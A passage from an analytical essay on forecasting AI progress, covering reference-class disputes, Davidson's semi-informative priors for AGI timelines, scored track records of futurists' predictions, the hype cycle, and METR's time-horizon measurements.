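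That argument is convincing if we assume that such minds exist, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when they will arrive. The weak inside view also had no track record. Yudkowsky wondered how often it had beaten simple extrapolation when the two disagreed, and admitted he found it hard to think of a historical example.

Hanson rejected the choice between superficial comparisons and deep causes, because every forecast ignores some details and which ones matter depends on the question. A hammer's colour does not affect how hard it hits, but it matters to someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall. For a system that grows by accumulating knowledge, he used concepts from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on his own concepts, which few others had tried.

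Yudkowsky replied that someone who puts brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category has mostly settled the conclusion before giving any evidence. A person can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of what its chemicals do to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky would say that one needs some idea of how the poison works to know which past poisonings are relevant. He is right, and this applies to Hanson's series too, because somebody had to decide that brain size and economic output belong on the same curve. But past cases are still useful, just as a doctor who knew only the poison's chemistry would be wise to ask whether anyone had survived it.

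Both men also pictured the wrong technology. Hanson listed hand-written programs and computer copies of human brains as the feasible routes to machine intelligence, and thought the two of them agreed on this. The leading AI systems of 2026 are instead large networks that companies train on data. A forecaster who reasons from causes can miss the one that turns out to matter, while one who reasons from growth statistics at least doesn't need to guess the design.

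### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accused people of choosing reference classes to suit their conclusions. He was answering a blogger called taw, who had grouped belief in a coming technological "Singularity" with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, good or evil. By taw's count, none of those beliefs had come true. Hanson compared the Singularity with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would use the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking far too cautious.

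He called this "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. He pointed out that everybody will know after the event which comparison was right, but this doesn't help anyone beforehand. People will say AI resembled the origin of life if one AI takes over, farming if the whole economy speeds up, and the prophecies of Daniel if nothing happens.

Yudkowsky accepted the studies finding that students finish their assignments later than they expect. In those studies, the many past assignments are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, so he compared predicting the new one to drawing another ball from the same barrel. But he saw no reason why those studies should lead people to ignore arguments about AI, which in his view has no such set of similar past cases.

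Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end it, but stood by his criticism of one post, in which Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. They then disagreed about aliens, where Hanson thought the obvious comparison was with past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, since he had used similar reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with people.

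Yudkowsky's suspicion is reasonable, but someone who wants a particular answer can choose causal arguments as selectively as precedents. A reader can check either kind of forecast by seeing how much the answer changes with an opponent's comparison. For instance, taw's count leaves out farming and industry, which did bring a new world, because nobody had prophesied them. The count measures how reliable prophets are, while Hanson's series measures how often the world changes, so a forecaster could use both.

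### Why tournaments are not stuck

The best reply to the complaint about tennis is that people who compete at forecasting politics also have to choose among reference classes, and base rates still help them. To predict whether a president will lose office this year, a forecaster could count all presidents, presidents in the same region or presidents facing mass protests. In a large forecasting tournament that began in 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave some of their team's forecasters less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases. The training improved their Brier scores by up to about a tenth.

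An imperfect reference class is still useful if it improves on the forecast someone would have made without it, and many people forecast badly when they rely on a story about how events will unfold. In the example of the president, the three classes might give 5%, 8% and 15%. If the true probability was anywhere near that range, even the worst of these estimates would be better than the 70% given by a forecaster who had been following the protests on television.

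Two differences limit how far this reply applies to AI. Tournament questions usually close within months, so forecasters find out when they have chosen a bad class and can choose differently next time. They also answer many questions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across a large number of predictions made together, but can't solve it for any one case. Forecasting whether AI systems will pass particular tests next year is much like answering tournament questions, but forecasting when machines will match people at everything is a single case, with no earlier arrivals to learn from.

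### Using several classes

Manheim argues that people choose a reference class based on the model they already have of how the world works. A demographer would class Kim Jong Un as a man in his thirties, while a political scientist would class him as a dictator. Since each knows something useful, Manheim advises forecasters to consult several models instead of arguing over which class is correct. He says Hanson and Yudkowsky start from different models of AI, and he expects a dozen AI researchers to supply at least a dozen more classes.

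This fits Tetlock's earlier findings. He collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes forecast better. This is only indirect evidence about AI, but many people in disputes over AI also explain everything by one big idea.

The difficulty is deciding how much weight each class should get. Suppose three classes give a capability a 2%, 10% and 40% chance of arriving by some date, and a forecaster gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The combined estimate is

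0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

Two-thirds of that figure comes from the class with the least weight. If the forecaster cut that class's weight to 5% and split the rest between the other two in roughly the old proportions, the answer would be about 7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 6% even with the original weights. Combining classes keeps a forecaster from relying completely on a bad one, but the forecaster still has to judge how to weight and average them.

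One reader of Manheim's post argued that a plain average across classes is a poor choice because some classes are less relevant than others and some nearly duplicate each other. Another asked how to choose between classes and offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem. Someone replied that weighting was the real issue, but pointed out that the number of possible classes is practically unlimited (thirty companies alone can be grouped in more than a billion ways) and that the ones that come to mind depend on a person's experience.

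Manheim replied that a forecaster needs a causal model to know which quantity to compare, and that better weights are not the main answer. His example was Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so its past price was a useless guide. If share prices move more or less at random from wherever they are now, a forecaster should look up the typical size of the movements. Traders had already estimated this in the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later. Manheim says he copied their estimates in the tournament and easily beat forecasters who had built their own models.

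He also warned against adjusting too confidently. In 2020 some people forecast Covid deaths with a rough curve and a wide margin of error. Others ran a hundred simulations and trusted the narrow range of results. When schools reopened or people changed their behaviour, the simulations were wrong in ways their makers had not allowed for. A detailed model of AI progress can mislead in the same way if it varies its inputs but leaves out events its makers didn't foresee.

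### Each year as a failed attempt

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to combine several reference classes into one probability. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knows only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

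Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events about which one knows almost nothing. Suppose that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After some attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2).

The rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real attempts began. After two failed AI booms, for instance, the rule would give the third a 1 in 4 chance of success.

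Davidson treats each year of AI research as an attempt to build AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. This method gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

That answer depends heavily on when the counting starts. Starting in 1800 gives 220 failures and lowers the chance to 7%. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 20 failures and a 43% chance.

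Davidson rejects the rule for a more basic reason: it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on counting each year as one attempt. It becomes 99% if an attempt lasts a month and 83% if it lasts two years, even though the choice of length is not evidence about AI.

He keeps the method but replaces the 50%. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *N*, then in his main version the chance in the next year, after *n* failures, is 1 in *N* + *n*. From the end of 2020, counting from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 works out as

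16 ÷ (*N* + 79).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. To choose a better value, Davidson uses four reference classes.

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, his cautious estimate is 1 in 300 for the first year, and his optimistic one is 1 in 50.
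- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If the method gave all of them good odds, it would predict an absurd number of revolutions per decade, so he takes 1 in 100 as a generous upper limit.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two, he gets an upper limit of about 1 in 130.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had solved them at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.

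Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant class and the conjectures the least relevant, although the conjectures have the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 for different choices.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1650 | From 1956 | From 2000 |
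|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 4.1% | 20% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The starting year matters much less when the first-year chance is low, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from 64 years of failure. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, those failures lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. This weakens the common sceptical argument that researchers have tried for decades and failed. In Davidson's model, a forecast much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

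### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tries units other than the calendar year. One is each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. He estimates that this total grows by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research generally, so a year of AI research contains roughly two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. Another is each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far.

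| One attempt is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate gives the three units equal weight, along with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and then gives less weight to any version that had expected AGI by 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, but the range still rules out both near-certainty and near-impossibility for someone who knows only what the person in isolation knows.

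Hanson and Hájek both reviewed the work before publication. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) complained that readers have to search the text for the key assumptions. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of that guide that the model is useless, because AI research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability.

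Davidson had anticipated something like this. He argues that the attempts are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much total effort AGI will need, and that his results depend much more on the inputs than on treating research as repeated attempts. He also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. This made AGI much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades the two versions gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of each other. They agree because the stepwise version doesn't specify how many steps remain, so it allows for the possibility that only one does.

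A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's own summary, argued that Davidson should expect AGI sooner. The commenter reasoned that the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive is growing fast, so most people who ever ask will live close to its arrival, and anyone asking now is probably one of them. This is deBoer's Copernican argument with the opposite conclusion. It has the same weakness of treating a person's place in history as a random draw, and it also assumes that interest will keep growing until AGI arrives.

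Davidson's cautious forecast was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. If attempts are measured by computing power, the field is therefore making them faster than that forecast implied, which means more failures so far but also more chances of success before 2036.

Davidson also calculated that his estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025. In the simplest version, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the estimate falls from 4.2% in 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

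The person in isolation would reach the same 2.6% whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or had learned to prove famous conjectures. Davidson says his model leaves out evidence of how close AGI is, which some people consider the most important evidence. He offers the result as a starting point for updating, so quoting the 8% as a complete forecast misuses it. Other methods used within Open Philanthropy gave earlier dates. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that a report comparing AI with the computing done by brains and evolution had a median of about 30 years, that Davidson's priors implied a much longer wait, and that a later model based on computing power implied a much shorter one.

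Davidson had not checked his method against history when he published it. He proposed listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and seeing whether the method would have given each one sensible odds. He also wanted someone to collect the technological predictions that sounded wildly ambitious between 1850 and 1920 and count how many came true.

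## How often predictions about technology have come true

People who use the hype heuristic seldom say what share of past claims failed, so the count that Davidson asked for matters to them. A few researchers have tried to measure that share by collecting old predictions and marking them right or wrong.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to check the predictions of the mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future. Arb looked only at their non-fiction. It collected 475 files covering about a third of that work, searched them for predictions, and hired contractors to help score the hundreds it found.

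The scorers rated each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous. They also separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would affect the economy or culture. The table is based on the totals that Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Its percentages leave out the ambiguous cases.

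| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right, what technology could do | Share right, economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 51% | 35% |

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) calls the results for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein neither great nor terrible. All three writers predicted capabilities more accurately than their consequences, which is a good reason to keep separate base rates for the two. But Asimov's score of 73% comes from only 15 predictions, and most of the predictions in the combined figure are Clarke's.

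In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier to make, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard. He has a stake in this conclusion, since he thinks AI could make this the most important century in history. He argues that today's AI forecasters work much harder than Asimov did, and that their claims would deserve serious attention even if they were only as reliable as his. That follows only if the claims are about equally bold, and a forecast that AI will transform civilisation is much bolder than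 one about phone screens. Arb's scorers also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. The writers were right on 40% of the boldest predictions overall, but Heinlein was right on only 1 of 17.

### Strict and generous marking

The programmer Dan Luu reached much lower figures. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing forecasters by their results. He gave credit only for predictions that had come true as written, and many predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score. Among the rest, he found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%.

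Luu also thinks Arb marked too generously. Arb gave full credit for a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport duller, and for a remark that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, which could hardly have turned out false. Luu would count near misses as misses. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss lowers the three writers' combined score from 44% to 37%, which is still several times higher than the scores of Luu's futurists.

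Kurzweil's record shows how much depends on the marking.

| Scorer | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A business partner, repeating Kurzweil's claim | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% right or nearly right |
| Volunteers | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About half true or weakly true |
| Volunteers | Made in 1999 about 2019 | About a quarter true or weakly true |
| Luu, averaging the volunteers' ratings for each prediction | The same predictions about 2019 | 3 of 105 true |
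| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% right |

The third and fourth rows use the same ratings. The difference comes from whether a "weakly true" counts as a success and whether one adds up all the votes or averages them for each prediction. Luu prefers averaging because the volunteers skipped predictions at will, so some predictions got many more votes than others.

A forecaster can also raise a hit rate by adding easy predictions. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull predictions, such as that the economy would not collapse and cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. His bold predictions, like unlimited life expectancy by 2011, failed. His overall hit rate of seven per cent is therefore probably too high for his boldest claims and too low for his modest ones.

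Readers of the same text can disagree about how many predictions it contains. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, asked AI models to extract the predictions from an article by Asimov. One model found as few as 6 and as many as 17 on different runs. A more consistent model found 15 where Arb had found 14. Ten of these matched, and the model gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. When the scores differed, the model's was usually harsher. Human reviewers can disagree more widely. One critic called Heinlein's predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*, a reply, rates them as mostly "both bold and accurate".

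Older studies fall in a similar range. Karnofsky cites a 2002 review that judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Two other studies reported 76% and 37%, but those numbers mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he reads them as 90–95% sure of each forecast. Karnofsky replies that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that come true nearly half the time. Both can be right, and a reader who knows about the overconfidence can ignore the stated certainty and start from 45%.

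### The hype cycle

The research firm Gartner takes a more hopeful view of exaggerated promises. Since 1995 it has placed new technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. In Gartner's account, a well-publicised invention raises unrealistic expectations, interest falls when the technology "inevitably" disappoints, and slower progress then leads to real use. If most technologies followed this curve, public disappointment would be a sign that a technology was going to succeed.

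Most technologies don't seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found results that conflicted with the firm's reports. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and came to believe that the typical technology does not follow the curve. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the charts' predictions held up "not that well." Smartphones, for instance, appeared on the recovery slope in 2006 without having been at the peak, and other technologies vanished from later charts. Mullany suspects that people believe in the cycle because they remember the technologies that recovered.

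In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fall into disappointment, six in ten never recover. These figures imply that about half of the technologies went through a slump, since a fifth is 40% of a half. The other half includes technologies such as cloud computing and solar power, which spread without one. The share that ended in wide use could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 70%, so the estimate of a fifth is not the success rate of hyped technologies.

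Gartner had also placed generative AI past its peak. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes researchers who compared that judgement with public data and found that AI's popularity was still growing. These studies all measure interest and use, not how often a promised technology failed to work.

Two newer projects come closer to measuring technical progress. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested how well statistical models predicted whether a technological capability would advance in a given year, with 2,393 predictions per model covering 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model that used only four facts about past advances better ranked cases by how likely an advance was than one that also used twenty facts about the products on sale. The larger model was overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability. This supports starting from a simple record of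 past progress, though the paper tested models fitted to data, not promises made by people.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviews attempts to predict which scientific topics will grow quickly, and finds that researchers have rarely checked such forecasts against an outside standard. The exception is work by Klavans and Boyack on about 100,000 groups of papers. They scored their forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases, with 25% as the pass mark. Their forecasts passed in six of nine fields. Finley's tornado warnings would have scored 23% on this measure.

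### Five famous predictions about AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five cases closely: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI research, John Searle's argument that a program can't understand language, Kurzweil's forecasts, and Stephen Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs would develop certain dangerous drives. For each, they asked what falsifiable predictions it made, what it assumed, and how reliable it would have looked at the time.

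By those standards, the Dartmouth proposal should have been the best of the early predictions. Its signatories included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, who were among the leading experts on computing. They thought a selected group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, which proved far too optimistic. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in the field, was openly hostile to AI researchers, but he was right about the limits of their methods. Armstrong and colleagues think he might have improved AI research if he had been less antagonistic.

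Experts tend to judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody had ever built a thinking machine, so the Dartmouth group's expertise was a poor guide to how long it would take. Armstrong and colleagues also found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and amateurs.

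The study suggests that people should distrust experts' confidence about dates and prefer explicit models to unaided judgement. It does not show that outsiders forecast better than insiders. Dreyfus is famous partly because he was right, and nobody has counted the hostile philosophers who were wrong. His success against the programs of the 1960s is also weak evidence about the very different systems that came later.

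Armstrong and colleagues test a model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson's series of growth jumps does badly on this test, because farming or industry could easily have begun much earlier or later if the climate or Europe's coal reserves had been different. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it.

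### False promises and false dismissals

Enthusiasts answer sceptics' lists of failed promises with lists of failed dismissals. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning, seven years before the Wright brothers flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A Boeing engineer supposedly said nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. According to the Big Issue, an Asimov story in which nobody would ever climb Everest came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

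Neither collection gives a base rate, because people remember only the striking cases. The enthusiasts' list omits every correct dismissal of a perpetual motion machine, and the sceptics' list omits the aeroplane. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has a hit rate of 4%, but can still quote 20 successes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same mistake when it credits science fiction with having "demonstrated predictive value" because stories described cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before they existed. Demonstrating predictive value would also require counting the stories about things that never came to exist.

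Some claims are too vague to score as right or wrong. The philosopher John Lucas argued from a theorem of logic that AI is impossible, but he set no limit on what a machine might do, so no machine could prove him wrong. Armstrong and colleagues suggest replacing such a claim with the closest one that could be proved wrong, in this case that advanced AIs will have trouble reasoning about themselves. The new claim is much weaker, and testing it would not settle whether Lucas was right.

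Counting late predictions as simply "false" will make people too sceptical about what is possible. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would fool about 30% of its questioners into taking it for a person. Programs didn't manage this until the 2020s. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would soon be dotted all over Mars. Arb read this as a forecast for 1983 and scored it as wrong, though robots have since explored several parts of the planet. As with speech recognition, the dates were wrong but the technology eventually worked.

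Few people have recorded how often sceptics of bold predictions turn out to be right. The closest thing to such a record comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against people with strong opinions. This is impressive because most of the bets were at even odds. But he chose which claims to bet against, and he was lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. His results are good evidence for doubting wild claims picked out by someone with judgement, but they are weaker evidence for doubting every bold claim.

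### What one false alarm can show

In 2024, Scott Alexander criticised people for arguing from a single false alarm, an old fear of coffee that now seems silly. He compared their reasoning to saying that AI must be a fish because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish. He then looked for a better argument that they might have in mind.

They may mean that most technologies turn out well, but they make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they may mean that the world has never ended, but many of their examples are fears of smaller disasters, and mass deaths from plague, war and AIDS did happen. If the coffee story is meant only to show that worried people can be mistaken, it refutes someone who is 100% certain that AI is dangerous, and hardly anyone is.

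The most plausible version is that the story reminds listeners of many other false alarms. Alexander replies that they could equally well remember dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who wants to use the reminder properly would have to show that false alarms are more common than missed dangers. He doubts that anyone has shown this or could, and admits that requiring such proof would rule out more than 90% of public argument.

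Alexander also admits that his own side argues from single examples. He had liked the AI researcher Stuart Russell's use of the story of Rutherford and Szilard as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but he now sees that one mistaken dismissal proves as little as one mistaken alarm.

How much a list of past examples shows depends heavily on how they were chosen. Suppose one person believes that 90% of past alarms were false and another believes that 50% were. If someone draws an alarm at random and it proves false, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first view is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Ten random draws that all proved false would give a ratio of about 357. But a speaker who went looking for ten false alarms would have found them whichever view was right, so those examples give a ratio of 1 and don't favour either view.

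### Were the old fears so foolish?

As Alexander mentions at the end, another flaw in the coffee story is that at least some of those who feared coffee were right about what would happen. Kings and queens worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

At a conference for business leaders, the investor Sarah Guo played down the danger of AI by saying that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. An essayist who worries about AI searched for anyone who had thought so and found nobody. Some Victorian doctors did wrongly believe that the shaking and speed of trains could drive passengers mad. But New Yorkers who feared electricity in the 1880s had seen overhead wires kill people, and they sensibly demanded that the companies bury the wires.

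Other cases are harder to score. There were few computer failures at the start of 2000, but programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the fault people feared, so the fear may have been justified. In 2008 some people thought the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had checked and were confident that it would not, so a forecaster who scored experts' fears separately from other people's would not have counted this one against the experts.

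The essayist expected this result before starting and looked at only a handful of technologies, so the search can't establish how often past fears were justified. It does show that the usual list contains alarms that were correct, alarms that people acted on, and some that perhaps nobody ever raised. Anyone who counts all of them as false will overestimate the base rate of false alarms.

### The range these records support

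These studies support a base rate of roughly 10% to 50% for claims that a technology will be able to do a particular thing by a date decades away. The upper end comes from Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, whose predictions about capability were right about half the time, or 42% if ambiguous cases count as misses. The lower end comes from Luu's strict grading of professional futurists, whose predictions mixed claims about capability with claims about use. A forecaster should start near the bottom of the range for a claim as extravagant as Kurzweil's boldest, and near the top for a specific claim that goes only somewhat beyond current trends.

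Predictions about how people will use a technology should be given a lower starting probability. The three writers were right in 35% of such predictions, and the hype-cycle studies are too imprecise to provide a better estimate.

The hype heuristic is therefore right more often than not about dated, long-range promises, but it is much less reliable than Alexander's security guard, who is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who starts by giving a prediction a 10% chance of coming true needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 9 to reach even odds. The range covers only predictions, because none of these researchers scored announcements that a system could already do something. Anyone who presumes that such an announcement is false therefore has no measured base rate to cite.

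## Extending measured trends in AI ability

The predictions that Arb and Luu scored were mostly individual judgements. People now often forecast AI progress by trend extrapolation instead. They plot each new system's score on some test, draw a line through the points and extend it.

People on both sides of the argument about AI say their reading of a chart of measured AI ability is the outside view. Those who expect fast progress say the modest default is to assume the trend continues, because that requires no theory of how AI works. Sceptics answer that fast growth always levels off eventually, so the default should be a curve that flattens. People who want evidence to override the hype heuristic also cite the chart as specific evidence, since every point on it is a test result.

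The data points in a measured trend are specific evidence about AI systems. But extrapolating beyond the last point depends on a base rate, which is how often similar trends continue, so a forecaster can accept the data and still doubt the extrapolation. Few people who appeal to this base rate have counted any trends to estimate it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known chart comes from METR, a research non-profit. It shows each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR began with 170 tasks and had 228 by early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

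METR first times people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that professionals typically make about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours count as two hours. Each AI system then tries every task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

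chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β).

The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). In *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong user tdo (2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These results imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and about 26% on an eight-hour one.

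According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the code would have been faster.

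In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which disputes the trend, quotes METR's forecast that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. The forecast follows from the doubling rate. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, gives 59 minutes as the best horizon when METR published. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that rate.

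Later estimates show faster growth. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further METR update, published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information and reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

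| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, recent systems | 3.6 months | 10 times |

### How firm the numbers are

METR has had too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably. During 2025 the best horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were that long. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

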